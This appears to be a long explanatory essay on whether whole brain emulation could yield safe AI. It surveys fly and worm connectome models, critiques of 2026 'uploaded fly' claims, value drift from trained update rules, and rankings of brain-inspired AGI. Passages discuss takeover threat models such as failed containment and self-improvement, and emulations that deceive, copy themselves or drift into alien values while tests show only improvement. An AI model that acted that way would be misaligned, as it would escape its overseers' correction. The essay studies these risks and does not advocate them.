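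Other tests were harder to pass by luck. Researchers had thought that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to food. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding but not stop it when the sugar was strong, and live flies behaved that way. Recordings also confirmed the model's prediction that one group of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna would barely activate a grooming neuron despite having 78 synapses onto it, while another group with 103 would activate it strongly.

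Of 164 testable predictions, 91% agreed with experiments, or 84% without the large screen. They concern feeding and antennal grooming, two short paths from sensation to movement. No neuron in the model fires at rest, so inhibitory neurons have no effect until others become active. The model therefore missed the effect of a cell type that seems to promote feeding by removing inhibition. It also misjudged a neuron that probably signals with peptides. When the team assumed that the transmitter glutamate excites neurons instead of inhibiting them, the model no longer showed bitter taste suppressing feeding, and they couldn't have determined from the map which assumption was right.

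### Setting the rest by training

Most models have many unknown values, which modellers often estimate by training. They hold the parts they know constant, guess the rest and run the model. Software measures how far the output is from a target, which may be recorded brain activity, observed behaviour or success at a task. It then calculates how a small change to each unknown value would affect the error, adjusts them all slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process.

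Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled the fly's visual system by keeping the measured wiring fixed and training the network to detect motion, which set 734 unknown values. They didn't train it on recordings of neurons, yet its activity agreed with about 25 independent studies, according to *Муха на экране* ("A Fly on the Screen"), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант. The wiring evidently ruled out many wrong solutions.

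Cowley and colleagues (2024) relied on behaviour instead, training an artificial network to predict what a courting male fly would do from what he saw. They reserved one unit in the network for each of 23 types of visual neuron. They then silenced these types in real males, and switched off the matching unit whenever the network trained on data from a fly with silenced neurons.

That last step addresses the main weakness of filling gaps by training. Suppose two neurons always fire together and a third fires just after them. Recordings can't show which of the two drives the third, so a model could assign all the influence to the wrong one and still fit the data perfectly. The error would appear only when the two neurons fired separately. Silencing one of them would show which one drives the third. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want experiments that disturb neurons as well as recordings.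 More detailed models need such experiments more, because they have more values to set. Schons notes that a realistic model of a single neuron can easily have 50,000 adjustable values.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety*, by Mineault and colleagues, proposes trained models with virtual bodies, called "embodied digital twins". A twin could be useful without a complete wiring map. But it might match its training data through the wrong internal causes. It would then be a simulation, not an emulation, and could go wrong in situations the data didn't cover.

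Both approaches are still at an early stage in the worm, even though scientists have had its wiring since 1986. Simeon and colleagues (2024) pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained networks that predicted neural activity fairly well for up to about 20 seconds. The networks had no senses or body and did not copy any individual worm. BAAIWorm, also from 2024, combines detailed models of neurons with a simulated body and surroundings, so that movement changes what the worm senses. The simulated worm moves in a realistic zigzag towards a target that attracts it. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes BAAIWorm as a model of one kind of behaviour, not a digital twin of the worm's whole nervous system.

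### The flies of 2026

In March 2026 Eon Systems posted a video of a simulated fly that walked, cleaned its head, turned towards a smell and ate. The next day the company said it had uploaded a fruit fly. Eon had connected Shiu and colleagues' brain model and a published model of fly vision to NeuroMechFly, an existing virtual body. Shiu now works at Eon and is also a co-author of the 2025 report.

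Eon had not released the new part, the connection between brain and body, as The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* pointed out at the time. The brain map that Eon used leaves out the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which contains the motor neurons for the legs, so something else had to turn the brain's signals into steps. *The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, 2026) describes the demonstration as driving the body through a few hand-chosen descending neurons, which carry commands out of the brain. Троицкий вариант reports that engineers designed the link from neurons to joints and partly trained it, and that Eon had published no peer-reviewed paper on the system by mid-October.

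Eon also mentioned 95% accuracy in its announcements, a figure the newspaper says is not in the 2024 paper. It may come from the 101 correct answers out of 106. Either way, it can't measure how faithfully the animated fly reproduces a real one.

Less than three weeks after the video, Bingni Brunton's group at the University of Washington showed how much a trained link can achieve by itself. They connected the wiring of a *C. elegans* worm to a simulated fly's body and trained a small network to translate the worm's output into leg movements. The fly walked with realistic coordination, even though a fly has more leg motor neurons than the worm has neurons in total. Nobody would call this an emulation of a worm or a fly, so a good walk is very weak evidence that a brain model is right.

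In September 2026 the research institute HHMI Janelia, with help from Google, released a connectome, or wiring map, of a male fly's brain and nerve cord together. The map included the leg motor neurons, and hobbyists soon had "fly brains" playing Doom and Beat Saber, a game of slashing blocks in time to music. Patrick Mineault, lead author of *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, looked for the source code and reports in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that most of the demonstrations he could check had no complete loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber fly said he had overtrained it on one song and it couldn't play others. Mineault adds that it made little use of what it saw. He writes that "the connectome is beside the point" in other projects that trained a flexible controller on top of the wiring or adjusted the network itself until it performed.

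### What the wiring does unaided

Two preprints from late 2026 describe attempts to do without training. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) applied Shiu and colleagues' constants to a map of a different female's brain and nerve cord. They tested 15 pathways with known functions against criteria they had written down in advance, and seven passed. In the escape pathway, signals reached the neuron that triggers a jump but didn't activate the jumping muscle's motor neuron until the team added a connection by hand. In a real fly, that step depends on an electrical junction missing from the map. A simulated smell activated 68% of the cells in a memory centre where 5–10% respond in real flies, and the team had to weaken one class of connections to 15% of its original strength to correct this.

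Minnick and colleagues then put the network in a virtual body and released it among walls and odour sources. It reached 95% of the sources, while a network with randomly swapped connections reached 18%. The body reached 2% when it replayed the original network's leg commands with its senses switched off. The researchers conclude that navigation needs the measured wiring.

Muñoz Arias rebuilt the experiment and found that a hand-written rule controlled the steering. The network contributed a single number, a rating of how attractive the smell was. The two results are compatible, because scrambling the wiring would spoil that number and make the rule steer badly, even though the wiring never computed a route. The comparison with scrambled networks can't show how much of the navigation the wiring accounts for.

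In Muñoz Arias's own models, built from the male and female maps, the wiring extended the proboscis towards sugar and made the legs resist a push. The simulated fly needed added controllers to stand, walk on six legs or stay stable in the air, though signals from the brain could steer those controllers.

His experiments also bear on whether generated wiring could replace a real brain's. When he swapped connections among neurons of the same type, so that each cell kept the right kinds of partner but lost its particular ones, the feeding response survived. It nearly vanished when he kept the partners but shuffled the number of synapses between them. In the male, the legs' resistance to a push depended on the particular partners as well as the synapse counts. Correct statistics for each cell type may therefore be enough for some functions but not others. A human cortex would probably tolerate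 generated wiring less well because, as Mineault notes, learning shapes much of what mammalian cortex does, whereas flies are born with very similar wiring.

Even the measured parts are less certain than they look. The male map has 124 million synapses and the female one 42 million, though they have similar numbers of neurons. Differences in how software detects synapses seem a more likely cause than sex. Muñoz Arias had to use weaker synapses in the male model to keep its activity selective. The constants don't transfer reliably between female maps either. With a strong sugar signal, MN9 fires about 93 times a second on Shiu and colleagues' map and about half as often in Muñoz Arias's female model. In Minnick and colleagues' model, which uses the same female map as Muñoz Arias's, it fires 1.9 times a second.

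### From small animals to people

Zanichelli and colleagues want to replace such guesses with rules they hope to learn from worms, young zebrafish and flies. Researchers would map each animal's wiring and molecules, record its neurons, and disturb selected ones. They could then leave out one kind of data at a time to find out which details a faithful emulation needs. Schons estimates that collecting data from 50 to 100 insects or fish would take three to eight years and cost about $100 million.

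Schons compares training on these pairs of recordings and maps to speech recognition, in which software learns from recordings paired with transcripts and can then transcribe new voices. For mammals, he suggests recording and mapping two small blocks of brain in each animal. One would always come from the same region, to show how individuals differ, and the other from a new region each time, to cover the whole brain. There is some evidence that this could work, since a synapse's size predicts its strength in mouse cortex. Schons still calls the approach "speculative and unproven" and says it might fail entirely. Neurons can extend well beyond a one-millimetre block, and nobody can yet track most chemical signals over time.

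Researchers can't count on being able to check an emulation of a human brain neuron by neuron. The best optical methods require genetic changes to the neurons, so human recordings rely on implanted electrodes. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes and picks up perhaps 300 to 1,200 neurons, roughly one in 100 million. If current trends continue, Schons expects it to be centuries before a whole human brain can be recorded at this resolution, if it ever can be. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise expect recordings to cover only a small part of large brains for the foreseeable future. More computing power wouldn't close this gap. According to the Allen Institute, scientists would still have to infer what some neurons do from their connections and molecules.

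### Why an upload would need generic parts

All of this applies to an upload as well. A scan of a dead volunteer's brain shows structure but not activity, so the modellers would have to infer how its neurons and synapses behaved from rules learned in other people's tissue, and probably in mice and fish too.

An upload and a generic emulation might run on the same neuron models and update rules, and differ mainly in whose wiring they used and how closely they followed it. A laboratory that had built a working generic emulation would already have most of the software for an upload, but would still need a detailed scan of one person. The upload would keep that person's character only to the extent that it lay in the parts the scan had measured, rather than in those the modellers had filled in.

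## How accurate must an emulation be to keep human values?

The main safety argument for uploading is that a copy of a decent person would have that person's values, so nobody would need to specify them. In Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the report of a two-day meeting of about thirty researchers, the organisers describe emulation as a way to make software minds that are "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains".

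Eth points out that engineers who build AGI from scratch would have to find a way to give a machine any chosen set of values, and to describe human values in terms it can use. Copying a brain could skip both steps, but only to the extent that the person copied has good values.

Even if the person is well chosen, the argument holds only if their values lie in features of the brain that the emulation reproduces, and if the emulation keeps those values as it learns from new experiences. Being "based directly on human brains" guarantees neither condition, since a generic emulation is also based on human brains but inherits nobody's values.

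### Responding and learning

A working brain model needs two kinds of rules. Forward dynamics describe how a neuron responds to its inputs over milliseconds to seconds, given its present state. Update rules describe the slower changes that make up learning. Suppose the person being copied is a nurse. When a colleague tells her a new patient's name, forward dynamics determine how her neurons respond to the sound and whether she can repeat it right away. Update rules determine whether she still knows the name at the end of her shift.

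*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the 2026 memo, separates these processes by timescale.

| Timescale | What changes | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | A neuron's voltage, and whether it fires | Forward dynamics |
| Hundreds of milliseconds to seconds | Synapses strengthen or weaken briefly with use | Forward dynamics |
| Minutes to hours | Synapses change strength more lastingly | Update rules |
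| Days to weeks | New synapses form and old ones disappear | Update rules |

The processes further down depend on more complicated molecular machinery, and neuroscientists understand them less well. Most brain models therefore leave out the update rules and hold the synapses fixed. The fly and worm models of 2024 work this way, and the 2025 report's definition of a minimal brain emulation doesn't require learning either.

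A frozen emulation of Ruth might pass for her in a short conversation. Her old memories and habits would be in the copied wiring, and the ongoing activity of her neurons would hold the last few words. Once that activity changed, the words would be lost. According to the memo, a frozen emulation could behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. It might sincerely promise to ring a patient's daughter, then forget the promise before the next patient came in.

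An emulation could lose the ability to learn without losing its values. People with severe amnesia forget promises too, but many of them remain recognisably kind or bad-tempered. Being unable to learn even offers some protection, because the emulation can't pick up bad values. But it would be of little use for research or other work that requires new ideas. The 2026 post arguing that emulation research does more harm than good predicts that a one-minute human would be about as useful as a modern language model. To do the hard work of making AI safe, uploads would have to think for months, so they would need the update rules.

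### Why the update rules are so hard to measure

To work out the update rules, researchers need to know how a neuron of a given type and state changes after receiving given inputs for a given time. Detailed scans need dead tissue, so nobody can scan the same synapse before and after it changes. Researchers could instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, kill them at chosen moments and examine them. Each neuron would take one to three months to grow and would supply one measurement.

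The memo estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion, but it treats the number needed as unknown. That number could grow quickly, since a thousand types of neuron, ten starting states, ten patterns of input and ten delays already make a million combinations. Neurons in a dish also may not follow the same rules as neurons in a brain. Simulating the molecules in a synapse would avoid the need for dishes, but with current methods each measurement would cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much.

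The experimenters also have to guess which delays matter. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes how animals learn to avoid a food if it makes them ill a few hours later, but not if the nausea comes within minutes or after several days. A 2015 study found a likely reason. A new taste sets off two chemical changes in certain cortical neurons after 15 to 30 minutes, and one fades after about three hours, the other after about eight. Researchers who assumed that a neuron's behaviour depended only on the last few seconds could record from these cells for years without making sense of the results.

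Another of Byrnes's examples shows how long such puzzles can take to solve, even when everybody knows what the answer should look like. When a mother's young suckle, oxytocin neurons in her hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, fire together every few minutes and release a pulse of the hormone, which makes milk flow. Neither synapses nor electrical junctions seemed to connect these neurons, and researchers took about two decades to explain how the cells synchronized. In their 2008 model, the cells release oxytocin and other chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals. The chemicals then spread through the surrounding tissue, a process that even a perfect wiring map would not show.

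Those researchers knew they were looking for a pulse every few minutes. Someone trying to reproduce Ruth's patience with difficult patients would have no target that clear, and might not notice for months that the model lacked this trait.

### Small chemical changes

The memo cites evidence from drugs and genes suggesting that small molecular differences can change how a person feels and learns. SSRIs, a common class of antidepressants, alter emotional processing and behaviour. Benzodiazepines, which are sedatives, impair the formation of memories. A change of one amino acid in COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, affects cognitive style. Sleep loss disrupts the process that makes new memories last, partly by interfering with protein production. From this evidence, the memo infers that an emulation with slightly wrong update rules might still be coherent, but would probably differ from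 the original much as a person changes after long exposure to a drug.

Some of the examples support this better than others. The memo doesn't give the size of any of the effects, and the COMT claim is the weakest, because studies disagree about whether the variant reliably affects thinking at all. Benzodiazepines strengthen the inhibitory signals between neurons within milliseconds, so their effect on memory shows that a small error in forward dynamics can spoil learning. The memo's division between robust forward dynamics and delicate update rules therefore seems too neat.

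The comparison with drugs is also partly reassuring. Millions of people take SSRIs, and hardly any become dangerous or stop loving their children. If copying errors did no more harm than SSRIs do, most uploads of decent people would still be decent.

A living brain on a drug, though, still has evolved ways of compensating for disturbances, while an emulation has only the compensating mechanisms its makers have modelled correctly. The memo raises the possibility that wrong update rules could push an emulation into states that no biological brain can reach. We have no medical evidence about what values a mind would have in such a state, and this seems a more serious worry than an upload that is a little more forgetful or emotionally flatter than the original.

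An emulation also needs update rules, which may differ from person to person. According to the memo, most differences between people probably lie in their wiring, so one set of rules might serve everybody with modest adjustments. Those adjustments could be worked out from a person's genes, by way of the proteins the genes produce. If so, Ruth's emulation would need her genome as well as her connectome. Without her genome, her wiring would change according to an average person's update rules.

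### Filling the gaps with something useful

If nobody can measure the update rules, developers can use machine learning to find rules that work. The post against emulation research gives the fullest argument that this undermines the reason for trusting an upload. We would trust Ruth's upload because it does what Ruth's brain does, for the same reasons, whereas a trained component does whatever its training rewarded.

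Developers can easily measure an emulation's usefulness by checking whether it solved a problem, learned a language or held a conversation. They have no comparable measure of whether it solved the problem as a human would, or whether it would treat people well in circumstances nobody has tested. There are also probably far more learning rules that make a mind competent than rules that make it human, so training will tend to settle on a rule that produces competence, whether or not it also makes the emulation human. Training the emulation to imitate people helps less than one might expect, since language models show that a system can imitate people fairly well without working the way they do.

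The post describes an emulation that is just like a human over 30 seconds but slowly becomes more alien, because its learning rules were trained to match only the performance of human learning. This might happen to Ruth's emulation if the developers copied her wiring and forward dynamics well but knew nothing about how her synapses change. They could train an update rule until the emulation learned new hospital software as fast as nurses do. In the first half-minute, the rule would change almost nothing, so the emulation would give Ruth's answers in Ruth's voice. But each later half-minute would start from the synapses left by the one before, so small departures from how Ruth learns could build up over the 2,880 half-minutes in a day.

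While learning the software, the real Ruth would also have grown fonder of some patients and warier of some colleagues. The developers didn't score those changes, so the trained rule may handle them differently or not at all. After a month, the emulation might use the software very well but be indifferent to the patients. If the developers tested only its work, they would see steady improvement.

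How likely this is depends on what the developers train towards, and some proposals aim at resemblance to the brain. *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads* describes a set of neural networks, one for each region of a brain. Each would learn to reproduce data from its own region, and together they would learn to reproduce coarse signals such as EEG, the electrical activity recorded from the scalp. Resemblance is a better target than usefulness, but an EEG signal blends the activity of an enormous number of neurons, so many different learning rules could produce the same signal. The memo's author is very sceptical that anyone could work out the rules from such coarse measurements.

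A commenter on Byrnes's post, who had joined a group on "Lo-Fi Uploading" at the 2023 workshop, would go much further and skip most of the neuroscience. Cameras and sensors would record everything a mouse does, and developers would train a network to make a simulated mouse behave the same way. A second network could then learn to predict the first one's settings from brain scans. With a person, this method might capture any values that often show in behaviour. But the values that matter most for safety concern situations that recordings would seldom or never include, such as being able to copy oneself or to deceive everyone at once.

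An upload could easily end up learning in a way that humans don't. According to the Foresight Institute report, Robert McIntyre of Nectome, a brain-preservation company, suggested in a talk at the same workshop developing transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, with unlimited context to capture the brain's slow changes. He also discussed a possible distinction between memories from before and after uploading. If the two did work differently, the upload would keep its human memories but learn everything new through a mechanism no human has.

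The post shows that trained parts could corrupt an upload's values, but not that they would. Measured wiring seems to have kept the trained model of fly vision close to the fly's actual visual system, and enough measurements might do the same for a trained update rule. But the fly model's synapses stayed fixed after training, so its success is little evidence about trained update rules. For now, a reasonable rough guide is that the more an upload relies on training, the less its values can be trusted, especially where training has set the update rules.

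### Does the brain forgive mistakes?

Eth expects minor copying mistakes to be tolerable because the brain is resilient to small disturbances. Neurology offers some support for this, since patients can lose a large amount of brain tissue to injury or surgery and still think and speak, as the memo points out. Eth sees no reason to expect the same resilience in AGI built from scratch.

The economist Robin Hanson has a more general argument that emulations can tolerate inaccuracy, which Byrnes quotes and disputes. Hanson argues that evolution designed the brain to process signals reliably, so the parts that carry signals should be fairly well isolated from a cell's many other processes. Modellers could then ignore most of those processes. Engineers have already done this with artificial ears and eyes, which let some deaf people hear and some blind people see without reproducing the biology they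 replace.

An artificial ear can work even though it sends the brain a crude signal, because a healthy brain spends months learning to interpret it. If an emulation reproduces the brain's learning incorrectly, there is no healthy brain to adapt to the error.

Whether the brain can tolerate an error also depends on whether many cells share it. A neuron might have 10,000 equally strong synapses, all active together. If the emulation gets the strength of each synapse wrong by about 10%, some too strong and others too weak at random, the errors mostly cancel. The neuron's total input will typically be off by 10% divided by the square root of 10,000, or 0.1%. If the emulation makes every synapse 10% too strong, the total is 10% too high. Many scanning errors are random, but a wrong update rule affects every neuron that uses it.

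Errors in learning can also build up. An update rule that made certain synapses 1% too strong each day would make them 35% too strong after a month and, if nothing corrected the error, 38 times as strong as they should be after a year. Living neurons have ways of pulling their activity back to its usual level, and the emulation would need accurate versions of those mechanisms. Randal Koene, who leads the Carboncopies Foundation, told the 2023 workshop that the field needed ways to limit cumulative errors, according to the Foresight Institute report.

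Brain injuries are therefore weaker evidence about uploads than they first appear, because a patient who loses part of the cortex keeps normal update rules in all the remaining tissue. A patient whose every neuron learned slightly wrongly would be a better comparison. The closest cases are the genetic and chemical ones, where character can change while intelligence survives.

The post's author accepts that an emulation doesn't have to simulate every protein and lipid. Byrnes also thinks modellers could leave details out, but only if they first understood what those details do. Until a model reproduces the behaviour of the whole system, its makers can't tell whether a missing detail matters, and even then they can't be sure that the match is close enough.

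No single percentage can describe the required accuracy, because it depends on how long the emulation will run. Emulating a person for half a minute might require only good wiring and forward dynamics, even with plenty of random error. Emulating them for a year would require update rules without even a small shared bias, and emotional systems that react to new events as the original person's did.

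### The learning system and the drives

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning system and a system of innate drives, which he calls the Steering Subsystem. The cortex is the main part of the learning system, and he thinks it runs one large learning algorithm that is much the same throughout. The drives come mostly from the hypothalamus and brainstem. They make things such as food, pain and company feel good or bad from birth, and the learning system learns over the years what leads to them. On this view, an adult's kindness grew out of innate reactions to other people, shaped by decades of experience.

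The system of drives would be much harder to copy than the cortex. Modellers who understood one patch of cortex well could apply much of that understanding to other patches. Byrnes describes the system of drives as a tangle of a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own job, such as tracking loneliness. He estimates that researchers characterise about ten of these groups a year. At that pace, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. He wants whole-brain wiring maps partly to speed this up, although a map alone wouldn't show which cells are responsible for compassion.

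Neuroscientists disagree about how uniform the cortex is, so the division may be too simple. If it is roughly right, a project could get the intelligence working long before it got the drives right. The oxytocin neurons that took two decades to explain are in the hypothalamus. So are cells, also cited by Byrnes, that help keep the body's daily rhythm through slow changes in gene activity. The parts of the brain that matter most for values may be the ones where a wiring map is least useful to modellers.

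If Ruth were uploaded with faulty drives, her cortex would still hold her adult habits and beliefs, and she might go on treating patients well for a while because she always had. But she would keep learning, and the faulty drives would guide what she learned. Her values might last for weeks or years before they wore away.

### An emulation with no past

A generic emulation with generated wiring wouldn't have that protection. It has no life history, so its values would have to come from its drives and upbringing. If the drives were wrong from the start, it would never have good values.

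The makers of a generic brain emulation could avoid producing an empty mind by copying the wiring of one adult donor's brain. The emulation might then inherit some of the donor's habits and attitudes without most of the memories behind them. Nobody would have chosen the donor for good character, and it would be hard to tell which attitudes had survived. Mixing in data from other people would make this even harder.

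There is still a weaker argument for trusting a generic emulation. Byrnes reasons that if humans can be good, a mind sufficiently like a human's can be too. A generic emulation with accurate drives could presumably come to care about other people much as a child does. This shows that a good result is possible, but not that it is likely, since the same drives and a bad childhood can produce a cruel adult, and some people grow up callous in loving homes.

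### Who would raise it?

The first difficulty in raising such a mind is that it might not be a child. Most of the donors would be adults, and much of the laboratory tissue would come from adults too. An adult brain that has learned nothing has never existed in nature, and adult update rules may not suit it. Children pick up language and form attachments during periods when their brains are unusually ready to do so. To give an emulation a real childhood, modellers would need everything they needed for an adult, and would also need to know how an infant's brain works and how its update rules change as it matures.

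An emulation would also need a body, at least a virtual one. Many innate drives respond to hunger, warmth, touch and faces, and an emulation that never received these signals might never develop the feelings that depend on them.

Somebody would also have to raise the emulation. Children in Romania's orphanages who received little individual care often had lasting trouble forming attachments, even though their brains and drives had started out normal. A laboratory that raised an emulation with engineers working in shifts would take a similar risk. Parents who committed to raising it for 18 years would do better, but a company would have to wait for them to finish.

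Waiting for an emulated child to grow up would be expensive. The memo estimates that running one emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. Eighteen years at normal speed is about 158,000 hours, so the computing alone would cost roughly $3 billion to $13 billion. The memo's top speed, five times that of a biological brain, would shorten the childhood to 3.6 years and cut the bill to between $0.6 billion and $2.5 billion. But to the child, human parents would then seem to move and talk at a fifth of normal speed.

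The obvious way around this is to have AI systems raise the emulation at whatever speed it runs. Its values would then depend on how those systems behaved. Someone would have to make sure they taught it the right things, which is a large part of the problem that copying a brain was supposed to avoid.

Raising an emulation would have some advantages over raising a child. Its makers could save a copy at the age of five, try several upbringings from that point and keep the emulation that turned out best. They would have a complete record of each upbringing, and they would need to succeed only once because they could copy the result. But if the emulations could feel anything, someone would have lived through each failed upbringing.

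### Checking without an original

Someone would also have to decide whether the grown emulation had turned out well, without an original to compare it with. Investigators can check an upload against the original person, or at least against old records and friends' accounts. If the upload behaves differently from the original, that is a sign of a copying error, even if nobody understands the cause.

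A generic emulation isn't a copy of a particular person, so its makers have no original to compare it with. They can check only whether it falls within the human range, which includes torturers and swindlers. An emulation could also fall within that range on every test and still be unlike any human who has ever lived. For example, it could combine ordinary warmth in conversation with no concern at all for people who are out of sight.

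The psychological tests that Eth recommends for uploads might help, but psychologists developed them on people. A low score for antisocial tendencies is evidence about a person because many earlier people who gave similar answers had similar tendencies. Researchers would have to establish that link again for a new kind of mind, and they would have no earlier cases to study.

The makers could check the emulation's parts instead of the whole. They might confirm that each modelled drive reacts as the corresponding cells do in living tissue, then compare the emulation's development with that of ordinary children, year by year. Checking the drives would be slow and would require the kind of understanding that Byrnes thinks uploading needs anyway. Anyone with that understanding could also build the same mind with different drives. Byrnes gives the example of a mind whose only drive is to maximise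 a share price.

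## Is a partly brain-like AI the most dangerous kind?

Many writers on AI safety regard brain-inspired AGI as the worst available route. *Neuromorphic AI*, a short LessWrong reference entry, gives the usual reasons. Such a system would lack both the closely copied human values of an emulation and the theoretical guarantees that a cleaner design might allow.

The ranking goes back to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which, as Eth summarises it, treats brain-inspired AGI as more dangerous than uploads or AGI built from scratch. In an article from the same year, Bostrom compares programmers who borrow from the brain to a student who copies a classmate's exam answers, because the programmers could succeed without fully understanding what they had built. For the same reason, he objects to brute-force methods such as genetic algorithms, which generate many candidate programs, keep the best and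 vary them again.

His complaint therefore applies to any method, brain-inspired or not, that lets people build a mind they don't understand. That includes uploading, which he thinks would need no deep theoretical breakthrough. An upload has an advantage over brain-inspired AGI only because it would inherit a person's values.

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) describes the same danger. It calls neuromorphic AI a "partial brain emulation" and suggests that such an AI might have human patterns of cognition without human motivations, which could make giving it safe goals harder. The paper adds little independent support, since this part of it draws heavily on Bostrom's book.

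Their model is more useful for showing what the ranking leaves out. It is a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to work out which combinations of failures cause an accident. In this one, a catastrophe requires six conditions: superintelligence through self-improvement is possible, somebody builds a system that can start the process, containment fails, people fail to make the system's goals safe, the system does not make them safe by itself, and nothing deters it from acting on them.

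A lack of human motivations mainly affects the two conditions about goals. Brain-inspired AGI might do better on other conditions. For example, Barrett and Baum suggest that review boards might control it more effectively than an AI that emerged from existing networks, because building it could require large, dedicated projects. They assign no probabilities, so we can't tell from their model which route is the most dangerous overall.

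### Eth's J-curve

Eth graphed the ranking, plotting expected safety against similarity to the human brain. The graph combines two effects. As similarity increases, the first lowers safety steadily, because a more brain-like system will tend to be messier and harder to align with whatever values its makers choose. The second raises safety, slowly at first and then steeply, because a system especially similar to a human brain already contains human values. Together they produce a J-shaped curve, in which safety falls from AGI built from scratch to a low point at brain-inspired AGI, then climbs to its highest level at uploads.

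The graph has no numbers, so the ones here are invented to illustrate how the two contributions to safety add up. Let similarity, *s*, run from 0 for a system unlike any brain to 1 for a perfect copy. Suppose ease of alignment contributes 0.5 − 0.4*s* and built-in values contribute 0.8*s*⁴.

| Similarity to the brain | Ease of alignment | Built-in values | Expected safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (AGI built from scratch) | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
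| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 (brain-inspired AGI) | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 1 (upload) | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Safety is lowest at *s* = 0.5, where the gain from a little more similarity exactly cancels the loss. The dip depends on human values contributing mainly at high similarity. If built-in values contributed 0.8*s*² instead, the low point would move to *s* = 0.25, where safety would be 0.45, only slightly below its starting level. If they contributed 0.8*s*, safety would rise steadily with *s* and there would be no dip.

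There is one good reason to expect human values to emerge late. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom's book raises the possibility that inheriting them would take a more accurate emulation than doing economically useful work. A brain-like system could then become capable well before it had human values. But nobody has measured either effect, so the curve illustrates Eth's argument but isn't evidence for it.

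### Two heights at the same point

A generic emulation would resemble a human brain in nearly every respect, so it belongs close to uploads on the horizontal axis. Its height on the safety axis depends on its drives.

Suppose two teams build generic emulations from the same scans. One models the hypothalamus and brainstem well, including the innate drives that, on Byrnes's account, human values grow from. The other gets the cortex working but can't understand the drives, so it replaces them with a simple reward for finishing tasks. The hypothalamus and brainstem make up only a few per cent of the brain's volume, so the two emulations would be about equally similar to a human brain by most overall measures, but only the first would have much chance of coming to care about people.

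A single curve can't show both emulations, because it has only one height at each point. With the invented numbers, the emulation with human drives would score close to 0.9. The other emulation would be just as messy but wouldn't benefit from built-in values, so it would score about 0.1, compared with 0.35 for brain-inspired AGI. On these assumptions, the most dangerous machine is an almost complete human brain with the wrong drives, rather than one that borrows a few of the brain's principles.

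The vertical axis has a similar problem, because much of Eth's case for ranking uploads above AGI built from scratch is that uploads could later help to build AGI safely. That help would come after the first upload, whereas the two effects in the graph are properties of the system itself.

### What counts as messy?

Eth's falling line is based on the assumption that a system becomes harder to align as it becomes more like a brain. But Eth also notes that brain-inspired AGI would require more conceptual understanding than an upload, though less knowledge of details. Its makers would at least understand the principles they had borrowed. They might still be unable to interpret the network that a simple learning rule produced. In that case the opacity would come from training, and an AGI built from scratch and trained on the same scale could be equally opaque.

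Messiness can also make a system safer. Eth, who argues for uploads, suggests that the brain's messy architecture may limit how quickly an upload could improve its own intelligence, which would give people more time to stop it. Brain-inspired AGI would presumably share some of this protection, but the curve reflects only the ways messiness adds risk.

The falling line also concerns how hard it would be to give a system *arbitrary* values. This difficulty matters a great deal to a developer who wants to write a new set of goals for a machine, but less to one who would be content with ordinary human drives and needs only to reproduce them accurately.

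### Could human drives make it safe?

Byrnes fears what people might do with the cortex's learning algorithm, but he doesn't think brain-like AGI has to turn out badly. He wants researchers to understand human innate drives well enough to build something similar into a machine's reward function, the part of a learning system that determines which outcomes count as good. His argument that a sufficiently human-like mind can be good would then apply to a machine that isn't a copy of a particular person or a whole brain.

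If Byrnes is right, developers could reproduce human values separately from human intelligence, and the low point in Eth's curve might disappear. They might also give human-like drives to a system whose learning algorithm wasn't based on the brain. That would be riskier, because a different kind of learner might learn different behavior from the same rewards. Enjoying other people's smiles may lead a child to be helpful, but the same drive might lead a machine to show itself pictures of smiling faces.

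The difficulty is that the learning algorithm is likely to come before an understanding of the drives. AGI requires a powerful learning algorithm, but almost any reward is enough to get useful work out of one. Byrnes therefore expects research on good reward functions to happen only if people deliberately pursue it, and the drives will be slow to work out. Bostrom's ranking and Byrnes's hope are compatible, because brain-inspired AGI could turn out well but could also turn out badly if companies build it as soon as they can.

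Bostrom and Byrnes differ more on how much assurance people should demand. Bostrom would like theorems about how a system will behave as it becomes more intelligent. Byrnes compares AGI to the next generation of humans, whose decisions we can't predict either. We try to give them good dispositions and don't consider it a failure that they will decide things for themselves. The comparison is appealing but imperfect, because our grandchildren will not be able to rewrite their own brains or make a million copies of themselves, as an AGI might, and human drives have never had to keep anyone with those abilities decent.

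### Is AGI built from scratch still the clean alternative?

Today's leading AI systems are neither copied from brains nor the comparatively clean designs Eth assumed in his 2017 graph. Engineers write the learning procedure, but training on an enormous amount of human text sets billions of internal values that nobody chose individually. Further training rewards the system for giving answers people approve of and for completing tasks. By Bostrom's standard, this is closer to copying exam answers than to working them out.

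If systems built from scratch are as hard to understand as brains, the falling line in Eth's graph becomes flat. With the invented numbers, ease of alignment would contribute 0.1 for every route. Expected safety would rise from 0.1 for AGI built from scratch to 0.15 for brain-inspired AGI and 0.9 for an upload, so brain-inspired AGI would no longer be the least safe route.

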